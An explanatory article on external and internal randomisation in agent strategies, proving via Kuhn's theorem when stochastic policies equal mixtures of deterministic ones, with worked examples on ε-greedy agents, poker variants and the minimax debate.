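# External and Internal Randomisation in Agent Strategies: When a Stochastic Policy Is Equivalent to a Mixture over Deterministic Ones

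## Two places where an agent's randomness can sit

In game theory and artificial intelligence, a strategy, or policy, is a rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. The agent may be a card player, a robot or a trading program. Many good strategies involve chance. A poker player who bluffs on a fixed schedule loses money to anyone who works out the schedule, and a learning program that never tries an unfamiliar action cannot find out whether it is better.

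An agent's strategy can be random in two places. In external randomisation, the strategy assigns fixed probabilities to the actions in each situation, and the only random step is drawing an action from them. In internal randomisation, the program that implements the strategy makes random choices while computing the action probabilities, which therefore depend on the outcomes of those choices. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014) use these terms in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* and hold that the two kinds are equivalent when all states and actions are fully observable. This claim is closely related to Kuhn's theorem in game theory, which dates from the early 1950s.

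### Histories and strategies

A history is the sequence of states and actions up to the present moment. In chess, it is the list of moves so far together with the positions they led to. A smaller example is enough for most purposes. Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing A or B each time, and nothing else changes. The history is A or B after the first move, and AA, AB, BA or BB after the second.

A deterministic strategy, which game theorists call a pure strategy, assigns one action to each history. "Play A first, then repeat the previous action" is a deterministic strategy for the small agent. It also specifies an action after B, although an agent following it never plays B.

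A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over deterministic strategies. The agent draws one before play starts and follows it to the end. For example, it tosses a coin once, then plays A throughout on heads or B throughout on tails. A behaviour strategy instead gives an action distribution for each history, and the agent draws from it independently every time it acts, as when it tosses the coin again before each move. In machine learning, this is called a stochastic policy with external randomisation. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, describe the difference between the two kinds of strategy as one of timing.

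Both coin-tossing agents play A with probability 1/2 on each move, so observing only one of the moves cannot distinguish them. Their distributions over both moves differ, because the agent that tosses once produces AA or BB, each with probability 1/2, while the agent that tosses twice produces each of the four histories with probability 1/4.

What an agent can see also matters. An information set is a group of situations that an agent cannot tell apart when it acts. If a card player does not know whether the opponent's face-down card is a king or a queen, both situations are in one information set, and the player must choose each action with the same probability in both. Under full observability, every agent and modeller sees all states and actions so far, as chess players do when they have a complete record of the game.

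Perfect recall is a weaker condition than full observability. It requires only that an agent never forget what it has observed or which actions it has taken. A poker player who remembers every card she held and every bet she made has perfect recall, though she never sees the other hands. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, distinguish perfect recall from perfect information for this reason. An agent under full observability has perfect recall because it sees the whole history before each move.

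Two strategies are outcome-equivalent if every history has the same probability under both, whatever strategies the other agents use. For a behaviour strategy, the probability of a history is the product of the probability of each action, given what came before it, and the probability of each change of state that followed. The definition covers all strategies of the other agents because two strategies might differ only in how they respond to a betrayal, for example, and would then give every history the same probability against an opponent who never betrays anyone.

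Main and Randour prove that two behaviour strategies are outcome-equivalent exactly when they assign the same action probabilities at every history the agent can reach while following them. For example, two strategies that play A at every reachable history are outcome-equivalent, even if they prescribe different actions after the agent has played B.

### Planning against strangers

The terms "external" and "internal" come from the practical problem of building an agent that must work with others without knowing beforehand how they behave. Albrecht (2015), in *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, gives the examples of an adaptive user interface, a robot that helps the residents of an elderly home, and a trading agent in an electronic market. People have little patience with a machine that needs a lot of trial and error, so learning each new partner's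 behaviour from scratch is a poor option.

In the type-based method, the user supplies a set of types, each a complete description of how another agent might behave. The types can be written by an expert or generated automatically from the problem description or past data. The agent holds beliefs about which type it is facing, updates them by comparing the types' predictions with the actions it sees, and picks the action with the best expected payoff under those beliefs. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's version, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), combines John Harsanyi's treatment of players with private information and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead.

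*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the history and returns a probability for each action. "Always play R" is a type, and so is "play L, R, R and repeat". A learning algorithm can also be a type, because the history contains the experience it learns from.

The formal setting is the stochastic Bayesian game. It has a set of states, a set of players with their actions and payoffs, and a set of possible types for each player. At every time step the game draws a type for each player from a probability distribution, and each player learns only its own. The players then act, the state changes with probabilities that depend on what they did, and the process repeats until the game reaches a terminal state. What ties a type to behaviour is the strategy function

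π(H, a, θ),

the probability with which a player of type θ takes action a after history H. For the type "always play R", π(H, R, θ) is 1 for every H. The same form, without the separate label θ, is in current use for AI agents: *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defines a strategy as a function from every history of joint actions to a distribution over the agent's own actions.

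The term "mixed" can cause confusion in this literature. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a distribution over types "mixed" whenever it does not put all its probability on one assignment of types, and their game redraws the types at every step. In game theory, a player using a mixed strategy draws a pure strategy once for the whole game. Suppose the two types are "always A" and "always B", with equal probability. If the game redraws the type at each step, the history AB occurs with probability 1/4, but under the mixed strategy it never occurs.

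### One set of odds for each history

Two of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's assumptions are directly relevant to where the randomness sits. One is Assumption 3, full observability of states and actions, under which the modelling agent always knows the current history before it decides. Albrecht's thesis states the condition more broadly, so that every player knows the history. The broader version is safer to use because the strategy function gives every player the full history anyway.

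In slightly simpler notation, Assumption 4 is that for any type θ and any history H there is a unique sequence of numbers χ, one for each action, such that π(H, a, θ) = χ(a) for all actions a. Randomisation is external if this holds and internal if no unique sequence exists.

The uniqueness assumption is mathematically redundant, because π is a function and a function gives exactly one output for any input. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy acknowledge this but state the assumption anyway, because a programmer who implements a type can break it without noticing. A function in a programming language can call a random number generator partway through, so two calls with the same history can return different probabilities.

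The slip leads to wrong predictions, because HBA uses the values χ(a) as the type's action probabilities both when it updates its beliefs and when it plans. If a type plays B one time in ten but its program returns probability 1 for A on some call, HBA treats B as impossible for that type at that moment, when it is only uncommon.

After stating Assumption 4, the two researchers write that "it can be shown" that internal and external randomisation are equivalent under full observability, and that the assumption therefore does not limit the types one can represent. They give an example at that point but no proof, and the thesis contains the same claim with the same example.

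The example uses ε-greedy action selection, which is common in reinforcement learning. An agent estimates that action A has a higher expected payoff than action B. It usually takes A, but with a small probability ε, here 0.2, it chooses uniformly between the two to keep exploring.

An external type computes the action probabilities beforehand. The agent chooses B only when it explores, which happens with probability 0.2, and then only half the time, so B has probability 0.1 and A has probability 0.9. The program returns (0.9, 0.1) on every call.

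An internal type follows the verbal description more literally. On each call the program draws a random number. With probability 0.2 it returns (0.5, 0.5), and with probability 0.8 it returns (1, 0). It never returns (0.9, 0.1) at all, but the overall chance of A is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9,

and the chance of B is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. Anyone who sees only the action that comes out has no way to tell which of the two programs produced it.

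### Draws that last

The calculation is correct for a single action, but agents in these games act repeatedly. Whether the match still holds after a second move depends on whether the program reuses its random number. A fresh draw is an internal random number that the program draws at each step and then discards. A persistent draw is one that it draws once and uses at several steps. Ordinary ε-greedy selection uses fresh draws, because the agent decides again at each move whether to explore.

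It takes one small change to make the draw persistent. Let the program draw its random number before the first move and keep it. With probability 0.2 the agent is now an explorer for good and returns (0.5, 0.5) at every step; with probability 0.8 it is greedy for good and returns (1, 0) at every step. On the first move nothing has changed, and A still has probability 0.9. Over two moves the probabilities are these:

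| History after two moves | External, (0.9, 0.1) at each step | Internal, fresh draws | Internal, one persistent draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| AB | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BB | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With fresh draws the moves are independent, so AA has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, just as for the external type. With the persistent draw, the greedy agent always produces AA and the explorer produces it a quarter of the time, so AA has probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. The probability of BB rises from 0.01 to 0.05, because only an explorer plays B and an agent that explores on the first move also explores on the second.

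A persistent draw is also harder to detect in testing. A programmer who suspects internal randomisation might call the type twice on the same history and compare the answers. Fresh draws will eventually give different answers, but a persistent draw gives the same answer every time until the programmer restarts the program. Full observability doesn't help either, because it covers states and actions but not a number stored inside a program.

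Persistent draws are not unusual. Albrecht and colleagues use one in an example about something else. Their player plays C if the other player chose C in the previous round; otherwise, with some probability λ, it switches to D forever. One random event therefore governs every later move. A person who decides on a whim to be difficult and stays that way all day behaves similarly.

Main and Randour model an agent as a machine with a memory. The machine can randomise its starting memory, its choice of each action, or the way its memory changes after each action. When it randomises an action, its memory can record the action but nothing else about the draw. A random starting memory or a random change of memory can affect everything the machine does from then on.

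The ε-greedy example supports Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's claim of equivalence for fresh draws but does not cover persistent ones, where the same first-move odds lead to different histories. The persistent agent might still have an external counterpart, with odds other than (0.9, 0.1) on the second move. Because the claim is general, assessing it requires knowing when an agent with a single action distribution for each history produces the same histories, with the same probabilities, as an agent that makes random draws inside its program, however long it keeps the results.

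## From internal randomisation to one action distribution per history

The persistent ε-greedy agent has an external counterpart, as does any program that makes random draws, provided that the draws affect the environment only through the agent's actions and that the agent can see its own past actions. After each history, the counterpart returns an average of the distributions the program might return, weighting each possible draw by its probability given that history. The short proof slightly generalises an argument that Harold Kuhn published in 1953.

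### Averaging over the draws

Fresh draws are the easy case. Suppose the program draws a number u each time it acts, with probability μ(u), uses it to pick an action distribution π(H, a | u), and throws it away. The external version returns

σ(H, a) = Σ μ(u) π(H, a | u),

where the sum runs over all values of u. For ε-greedy selection this is the calculation that gave 0.9 and 0.1. The match holds for histories of any length because the number drawn at one step carries no information about the number drawn at the next. The probabilities μ(u) may change with the history, as they do for an agent that explores less as it gains experience.

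A persistent draw needs more care, because the agent's past actions are evidence about it. Let the program draw z once, before play, with prior probability λ(z). Take a history H that passes through the shorter histories H₀, H₁ and so on up to Hₙ = H, and let aₖ be the agent's action after Hₖ. For a fixed z, the probability of H is a product of three kinds of factor: the agent's probabilities for its own actions, the other agents' probabilities for theirs, and the environment's probabilities for the changes of state. Only the agent's factors involve z. Collect them in

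W(H | z) = π(H₀, a₀ | z) × π(H₁, a₁ | z) × … × π(Hₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁ | z)

and write O(H) for the product of all the others. The probability of H given z is then W(H | z) O(H). Averaging over z gives the probability of H under the internal program,

P(H) = W(H) O(H), where W(H) = Σ λ(z) W(H | z).

Someone who knows the program and has watched the whole history can now use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each value of z is. The factor O(H) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

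λ(z | H) = λ(z) W(H | z) / W(H).

These weights depend only on the history. The other agents' actions can affect them, because π(H, a | z) can depend on those actions, but the probabilities with which the other agents chose them do not. HBA can update its beliefs about a partner's type in the same way. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's "product posterior" multiplies each type's prior by the probabilities that the type gave to the observed actions, then normalises.

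The external strategy is the average under these weights:

σ(H, a) = Σ λ(z | H) π(H, a | z).

To see that it reproduces the program's behaviour, substitute the weights. The numerator becomes Σ λ(z) W(H | z) π(H, a | z), which is W for the history extended by the action a. So at each step σ equals the new value of W divided by the old one. Multiplying the steps together gives

(W(H₁) / W(H₀)) × (W(H₂) / W(H₁)) × … × (W(Hₙ) / W(Hₙ₋₁)) = W(Hₙ),

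since everything in between cancels and W(H₀) = 1. Multiply by O(H), and the external strategy gives H the probability W(H) O(H), exactly as the internal program does. Nothing in the argument restricts the other agents' strategies, so the two are outcome-equivalent.

An example with a second player shows this cancellation. An agent tosses a fair coin before play. On heads it always plays A; on tails it plays A first and then copies the other player's previous action. The other player plays B in the first round with probability q. If that happens, both versions of the agent have played A so far, so each keeps its weight of 1/2, and the agent's next action is A or B with equal probability. This holds for both q = 0.01 and q = 0.99, because q changes the probability of the history by the same factor under heads and tails.

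### The agent that decides once whether to explore

Suppose that the first action of the persistent ε-greedy agent was A. The explorer had prior 0.2 and gave A probability 1/2, so its unnormalised weight is 0.1. The greedy agent's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. After normalising, the explorer has probability 1/9 and the greedy agent 8/9, and the next action is A with probability

1/9 × 1/2 + 8/9 × 1 = 17/18.

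After B, only the explorer is possible, so the next action is A with probability 1/2. The external strategy therefore plays A and B with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on the first move, (17/18, 1/18) after A and (1/2, 1/2) after B.

These odds give the same figures as before for the persistent draw. AA has probability 0.9 × 17/18 = 0.85, and BB has probability 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.

Over longer runs, this agent differs more and more from one that draws independently at each step. After a run of n A's, the explorer's weight is 0.2 × (1/2)ⁿ against 0.8 for the greedy program, so after ten A's the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the agent is greedy. After a single B, the distribution is (1/2, 1/2) for the rest of the game. The probability that the agent has played only A falls towards 0.8 but stays above it, because the agent is greedy for the whole game with probability 0.8. With independent (0.9, 0.1) draws,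 this probability tends to zero.

A programmer could write this external type without storing any random number. The function would check whether the history contains a B and, if not, count the A's. It would return the same distribution every time it is called on the same history, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's Assumption 4 requires, and HBA could plan with it. It would be a mistake to average the program's outputs once, at the start, and return (0.9, 0.1) from then on.

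### When the memory itself changes at random

Some programs fall between the two cases. They keep a hidden internal state for a while and change it at random as they go. Main and Randour give a rule that covers all of them, even when the machine's starting memory, its actions and its memory changes are all random. Let μ(m) be the probability that the machine is in memory state m, given the history so far. When the agent plays a, the updated probability of state m is

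μ′(m) = Σ μ(m′) · out(m′, a) · up(m′, m) / Σ μ(m′) · out(m′, a).

Both sums run over the old memory states m′. Here out(m′, a) is the probability that the machine plays a in memory state m′, and up(m′, m) is the probability that it then moves from m′ to m. Both probabilities may also depend on the current state of the game, and up may depend on the other player's action. The numerator weights the probability of each old state by out(m′, a), then applies the update. The denominator is the total probability of a. The external strategy then plays each action a with probability Σ μ(m) · out(m, a), summing over m.

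The proof is the same as before. Each denominator is the external strategy's probability of the action just played, and multiplying the denominators along a history gives the machine's total probability of taking those actions.

Suppose the explorer of the previous example becomes greedy with probability 1/2 after each action, and a greedy agent stays greedy. After A, the probability that the agent was exploring is 1/9, so the probability that it is still exploring is 1/18. It therefore plays A next with probability 17/18 + 1/18 × 1/2 = 35/36, compared with 17/18 if the explorer never switches. After B, the agent must have been exploring, but by its next action it is greedy with probability 1/2, so it plays A with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

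Persistent and fresh draws are the two extreme cases of this rule. If the memory never changes, the rule reduces to the weights λ(z | H). If the machine redraws its memory from the starting distribution after every action, regardless of the history, μ never changes and the plain average is correct.

### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists usually start from a mixed strategy, in which each possible draw selects a complete deterministic strategy. Every factor in W(H | z) is then 0 or 1. A deterministic strategy either would have made all the agent's past choices or would not, and the weighted average becomes a ratio of two probabilities:

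probability of drawing a strategy that fits the history and plays a next / probability of drawing a strategy that fits the history.

Kuhn's ratio turns a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy. Take an agent that draws "always A" with probability 1/2, "A, then B" with probability 1/3 and "always B" with probability 1/6. Its first move is A with probability 5/6. After A, the agent must have drawn "always A" or "A, then B", so its second move is A with probability (1/2) / (5/6) = 3/5. The history AA therefore has probability 5/6 × 3/5 = 1/2, the same as the probability of drawing "always A".

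Main and Randour use the same idea for a machine that randomises only its starting memory. Their external version keeps a list of the possible starting states and, for each one, the memory state the machine would be in by now. After each action, it removes the starting states that would have led to a different action. It then chooses the next action at random, giving each action a probability proportional to the total original probability of the remaining starting states that lead to it. They describe this as postponing the initial randomisation and spreading it over the later moves.

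Unlike the examples so far, Kuhn's theorem covers players who do not see everything. It states that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an outcome-equivalent behaviour strategy. (The theorem also has a reverse direction, from behaviour strategies to mixed ones.) A behaviour strategy must use one action distribution for a whole information set, so the ratio must have the same value at every history in the set. Perfect recall ensures this because all the histories in the set contain the same past actions and observations of the player, so a deterministic strategy that fits one of them fits them all. For example, the card player who cannot tell whether the opponent holds a king or a queen has made the same bets in either case. The king may be more likely than the queen, but that difference is part of O(H), which does not affect the ratio.

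The result circulated before Kuhn's paper appeared. Thompson (1952), in the RAND memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits Kuhn with proving that perfect recall is sufficient for the equivalence and adds a proof that it is necessary. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn’s Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, recover the equivalence without the game tree Kuhn used. They describe a game only by who decides and what each decision can depend on, without specifying an order of moves, and assume a corresponding form of perfect recall.

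The theorem has made large games much easier to solve. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic strategies, so a mixed strategy needs 1,023 numbers, while a behaviour strategy needs ten. Programs that play variants of poker rely on this reduction. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) reports that researchers had solved poker games with millions of information sets using a method that works directly with behaviour strategies.

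### How much freedom is left

External strategies that imitate the same internal program can differ only at histories the agent never reaches. This follows from Main and Randour's criterion for outcome-equivalence, which itself follows from the way the probabilities multiply.

Suppose first that σ and τ are outcome-equivalent. Take a history H that σ can reach, and let the other agents use a strategy that makes H possible. Given H, the probability of action a followed by a possible reply and new state is σ(H, a) times factors that do not depend on σ. Outcome-equivalence makes this probability the same under τ, and the other factors are also the same, so σ(H, a) = τ(H, a).

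Conversely, suppose that σ and τ agree at every history σ can reach. Then the products of their action probabilities are equal for each of these histories. Any other history has a first step at which σ assigns probability zero to the action taken. Since σ can reach the history before that step, the strategies agree there, and τ also assigns probability zero to that action.

The persistent ε-greedy agent can reach every history, because the explorer gives both actions positive probability. The external probabilities of 0.9, then 17/18 or 1/2, are therefore the only ones that reproduce its behaviour.

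### What the proof assumes

O(H) cancels only if the draw z is independent of the randomness in the environment and in the other agents, and the other agents react only to the history. If the agent seeds its random numbers from a source that also affects the next state, or if an opponent can read z from the agent's memory, the remaining factors also depend on z and no longer cancel.

The agent must also be able to condition on its own past actions, because the external strategy uses them to infer the draw. An agent that doesn't know it has just played A cannot switch to 17/18.

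Other restrictions are only for convenience. If z can take a continuum of values, an integral replaces the sum. The game can also last forever, as in Main and Randour's work, because the probabilities of all finite histories determine the probability of every event in an infinite play.

### Histories the agent would never produce

Kuhn's ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero. If an agent draws "always A" or "always B" with equal probability, no deterministic strategy in the mixture is consistent with the history AB, and the ratio is 0/0. Main and Randour leave the strategy undefined at such histories and show that any way of defining it there gives the same probabilities over plays. This is enough for outcome-equivalence, but a program must still return an action if it is called at such a history, for example after a mechanical fault makes a robot play B when its strategy chose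 A.

One way to get a value is to add a small chance of error, so that every deterministic strategy has positive probability and the ratio exists everywhere, and then let that chance shrink to zero. The result depends on which errors one assumes. Suppose the agent also draws "A, B, A" with a tiny probability δ and "A, B, B" with probability 3δ. After AB, the next action is A with probability 1/4, however small δ is. Reversing the two error rates gives 3/4, and nothing in the original mixture favours either number.

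A history can also have probability zero because of what the other players do. Kuhn's ratio still works then, because it involves only the agent's own strategies. The choice of mixed strategy can still cause trouble, because a strategy can be optimal for the game as a whole and yet play badly in a situation that a sensible opponent never allows. Ponssard (1974), in *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, gives a small example. Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 0 or hand the move to player 2, who then chooses whether player 1 wins 1 or loses 1. If player 2 gets to move, the right choice is clearly to make player 1 lose. But any strategy that lets player 1 win with probability up to 1/2 is also optimal for player 2, because it gives player 1 no reason to hand over the move.

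Ponssard's main example is a small poker game. Player 1 receives a high or a low card and may drop, raise by one or raise by two. Player 2 sees the raise but not the card, and may drop or call. In optimal play, player 1 never raises by one. Player 2's optimal mixed strategies look quite different. One plays each of three complete plans with probability 1/3: always drop, always call, and call a raise of one but drop against two. Another plays the third plan with probability 2/3 and the opposite plan, which drops against one and calls two, with probability 1/3. Kuhn's ratio turns both into the same behaviour strategy, which drops with probability 1/3 against a raise of one and 2/3 against a raise of two.

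All of player 2's optimal strategies reply to the raise of two in the same way, but after the raise of one, any probability of dropping between 1/3 and 1/2 is optimal. Ponssard compares three ways of choosing within this range, each based on a different assumption about how player 1 comes to make the mistake, and they give probabilities of 1/3, 7/15 and 4/9. They differ because player 2's belief about player 1's card is undetermined. Mixing makes sense for player 2 only if the card is high with probability exactly 2/3, and a move that should never happen provides no evidence for that or any other probability. In an earlier paper, *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, Ponssard (1974) asks whether there could be an "optimal" mistake.

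This problem can also arise in software. Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game in which Bob hides a penny heads or tails up and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a penny as a present, though he has no reason to. A standard program computed a strategy for Alice that guesses at random if there is no present and always guesses heads if there is one. The strategy is optimal for the whole game, but after a present it guarantees her only one penny, while a random guess would guarantee one and a half on average. Miltersen and Sørensen instead use a proper equilibrium, which assumes that opponents make mistakes very rarely and make worse mistakes much more rarely still. Under this assumption, Alice also guesses at random after a present. They show how to compute such a strategy in polynomial time in the size of the game tree.

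### Aumann and Maschler's objection

Optimal strategies can also prescribe questionable moves at positions that do occur. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) argued this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Under the minimax principle, each player chooses the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff. Because Kuhn's theorem guarantees that optimal mixed strategies have equivalent behaviour strategies, the usual conclusion was that players would do well to follow those behaviour strategies move by move. Aumann and Maschler gave examples that they believed cast doubt on this conclusion.

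In the example from Kono (2013), *Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy*, chance first picks one of two branches. Player 1 sees which one and chooses an action only on the first branch. Player 2 then chooses without knowing the branch or player 1's choice. Since player 1 has just one decision, their mixed strategy and behaviour strategy are the same pair of probabilities.

The following payoffs illustrate the difficulty. Each branch has probability 1/2. On the first, both players name A or B, and player 1 wins 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. On the second, player 1 wins nothing if player 2 names A and 1/2 if player 2 names B. The best strategy player 1 can choose before the game is to name A with probability 3/4. It yields 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 if player 2 names A and 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8 if player 2 names B. An even mix guarantees only 1/4, because player 2 can name A.

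Now suppose player 1 knows that chance has picked the first branch, so the second no longer matters. Naming A with probability 3/4 now guarantees only 1/4, because player 2 may name B, while an even mix guarantees 1/2. Player 1 can apparently improve on the optimal strategy by reconsidering at this point. The optimal strategy also depends on how likely the other branch was. If the first branch had probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, player 1 should name A with probability 7/12. Kono reports that Aumann and Maschler found it strange that a player who knows the outcome of a chance event should still take its odds into account.

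Several replies to the paper appeared in the same journal, *Management Science*. The first was P. T. Taylor's "Resolution of a Paradox: Minimax Rehabilitated" (1972). In "Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle" (1974), Morton Davis wrote that Aumann and Maschler had reopened questions "that had long been considered settled". Maschler and Aumann answered both in "Response to Taylor's 'Resolution of a Paradox'" (1974).

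Ponssard explains the problem in the earlier of the two papers. At the start of a zero-sum game, if both players use optimal strategies, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and neither can lose if only the other player changes. At a particular information set within the game, only the first property is guaranteed to hold. In the example above, player 2's optimal strategy is an even mix, against which player 1 wins 1/2 on the first branch whatever she names, so she gains nothing by switching. But if player 2 departs from the even mix, her payoff there can drop to 1/4.

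The same thing happens in Ponssard's poker game after a raise of two, which does occur in optimal play. If player 2 drops, they lose exactly 1. If they call, they lose 3 against a high card and win 2 against a low one. Since player 1 sometimes bluffs, the card is high with probability 3/5, so calling also loses 1 on average. Player 2's optimal strategy calls a third of the time. If player 1 raised by two only with a high card, this strategy would lose 5/3 on average, so at that point always dropping has the better guarantee. But if player 2 always drops, player 1 can raise by two with every card and win 1 every time. When high and low cards are equally likely, that is more than the 5/6 that player 1 can expect against optimal play.

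Ponssard concludes that the minimax principle suits games in which players commit to whole strategies before play, and that both properties seem to hold throughout only in games of perfect information. Kono objects to the comparison itself. Player 2 does not know that player 1 has reached her move, so player 1's payoff conditional on reaching it is not common knowledge, and Kono argues that one cannot use it to look for an equilibrium.

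The objection does not count against Kuhn's theorem. A player 1 who draws a complete plan before the game and one who randomises at the move both name A with probability 3/4, and both are guaranteed 1/4 once the first branch is known. If player 1 switches to the even mix at that point, and player 2 expects the switch and always names A, player 1's expected payoff from the whole game falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

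## From a stochastic policy to a mixture over deterministic strategies

The reverse conversion, from a behaviour strategy to a mixed one, is simpler. An agent that draws each action from a fixed distribution can make all its draws before play. It draws one action for each possible history, using that history's distribution, and records the results in a list. The list is a deterministic strategy because it gives an action for every history, and during play the agent only looks up its next move.

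Thompson credits this direction of the equivalence to Norman Dalkey, a colleague at RAND, and says it is useful because it can be much easier to solve a game in behaviour strategies first and then work out a mixed solution from the result.

### Drawing every action in advance

Take a game with finitely many histories and an external strategy σ. A deterministic strategy s names the action s(H) at each history H where the agent has to act. Give it the weight

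w(s) = Π σ(H, s(H)),

where the product runs over all those histories, including the ones that s itself would never reach. This is the probability that independent draws produce exactly the list s, so the weights add up to 1.

Now take a history H in which the agent played a₀ after H₀, a₁ after H₁ and so on up to aₙ₋₁ after Hₙ₋₁. A deterministic strategy fits H if it names those actions at those points, and it may name anything elsewhere. Add up the weights of all the strategies that fit. At every other history the sum runs over all available actions, whose probabilities add up to 1, so those factors disappear and

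σ(H₀, a₀) × σ(H₁, a₁) × … × σ(Hₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

remains. This is W(H), the agent's own contribution to the probability of H. The other agents and the environment contribute the same factor O(H) as before, so the mixture and the external strategy give H the same probability.

For the external ε-greedy agent, which plays A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at every step, two deterministic strategies produce the history AB. Both play A first and B after A, but they differ in what they would play if the first action were B. The one that would then play A has weight 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the one that would play B has weight 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. These weights sum to 0.09, the probability of AB when the agent draws its action at each step.

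Drawing the actions in advance makes no difference because a play meets each history at most once. Every move makes the history longer, so the agent never returns to an earlier one and uses each pre-drawn action at most once. An action drawn in advance has the same odds as one drawn on the spot, as long as nobody has seen it beforehand, and actions drawn for histories that never occur have no effect on the play.

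The argument would fail if the agent could reach the same information set twice in one play. It would then take the action in the same envelope both times, whereas under a behaviour strategy it would draw again, and Maschler and colleagues show that in some games a behaviour strategy has no equivalent mixed strategy. The construction does not require perfect recall, though, because it still works for a player who forgets some of her earlier moves, as long as no information set comes up twice in one play. Heymann and colleagues, who make one independent draw per information set, do not assume perfect recall.

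Because the draws are independent, different people can make them. Thompson considers a "player" that is a team whose members cannot agree on a common strategy between plays or communicate enough during them. Each member can fill her own envelopes in private, and the team then follows the product mixture. The team may be unable to play other mixed strategies. For example, two members who must both play A or both play B, with equal probability, need a shared coin flip.

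Applying Kuhn's ratio to the product mixture recovers the original behaviour strategy σ. The strategies that fit H and play a next have total weight W(H) σ(H, a), and those that fit H have total weight W(H), so the ratio is σ(H, a) wherever W(H) is positive. However, converting a mixed strategy to a behaviour strategy and back need not recover the original mixture.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

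Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each of two moves. It has three decision points: the start, after A and after B. With two actions at each, there are 2³ = 8 deterministic strategies, and each has weight 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The table lists the strategies with these weights and two other sets of weights.

| First move | Move after A | Move after B | History | Independent draws | Second move fixed in advance | Repeat or switch |
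|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | AA | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A | A | B | AA | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A | B | A | AB | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A | B | B | AB | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | A | A | BA | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | A | B | BB | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | B | A | BA | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | B | B | BB | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

In all three mixtures, each of the four histories has probability 1/4. The agent in the sixth column tosses two coins before play and uses the second for its second move, whatever the first move was. The agent in the last column also tosses two coins, but the second decides whether it repeats its first move or switches. These two mixtures use four strategies each. No mixture can use fewer and still produce all four histories, because each deterministic strategy produces only one.

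Suppose the agent has played AA. What would it have played second if its first move had been B? The answer is A if it fixed its second move in advance, and B if it had decided to repeat its first move. If it drew a move independently for every history, A and B are equally likely. All three agents produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so no amount of watching them play can answer the question.

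Only one behaviour strategy reproduces this agent, because a fair coin can reach every history, but many mixtures do. Each history's probability of 1/4 can be split in any proportion between the two deterministic strategies that produce it, which leaves four numbers free. Some of these mixtures respond differently to a fault. For example, a mixture with weight 1/4 on each of the strategies in rows 1, 3, 5 and 6 also makes the histories equally likely. But if a fault turns a planned first move of A into B, an agent using this mixture always plays A next, while the agent with independent draws still plays A only half the time.

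Thompson found the same contrast. Equivalent mixed strategies can differ in ways that equivalent behaviour strategies cannot. The mixed strategies equivalent to a given one form a convex set, so any weighted average of them is equivalent too. In his example, a small game, no two distinct behaviour strategies are equivalent, but the mixed strategies fall into one-dimensional families of equivalent strategies.

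In a simple game of this kind, an opponent plays X or Y, and the player sees the move and replies with A or B. Suppose she replies A to X with probability p and A to Y with probability q. Let t be the weight of the strategy "A to both". Then "A to X, B to Y" has weight p − t, "B to X, A to Y" has weight q − t, and "B to both" has weight 1 − p − q + t. Any t that makes all four weights non-negative gives the same reply probabilities. With p = q = 1/2, t can be anything from 0, where the replies to X and Y always differ, to 1/2, where they are always the same. Independent draws give t = 1/4. Thompson shows that, under perfect recall, each family of equivalent mixtures matches exactly one family of equivalent behaviour strategies.

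A program with a given random seed is also a deterministic strategy, because the seed fixes every number the generator will return. Suppose the program uses the second number for its second move and plays A if the number is below 1/2. Its second move is then the same after A as after B, as in the sixth column. If the program instead lists the previous action first and picks the first item on the list when the number is below 1/2, it is the repeat-or-switch agent. Rerunning the program with the same seed but a different first move therefore shows a developer how the program uses its random numbers, which the action probabilities alone do not determine.

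Heymann and colleagues' analysis shows which links between draws are harmless. They treat each move as belonging to a separate decision-maker, who draws a rule for responding to whatever he may observe. In what they call a product-mixed strategy, the decision-makers draw independently of each other, but each one's responses to different observations may be linked in any way. The behaviour strategy is then a plain average, with no need to update on past actions. Both four-strategy mixtures in the table are product-mixed, but the strategy of the agent that repeats its first coin toss for every move is not, because its second rule depends on its first.

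### How many strategies the mixture needs

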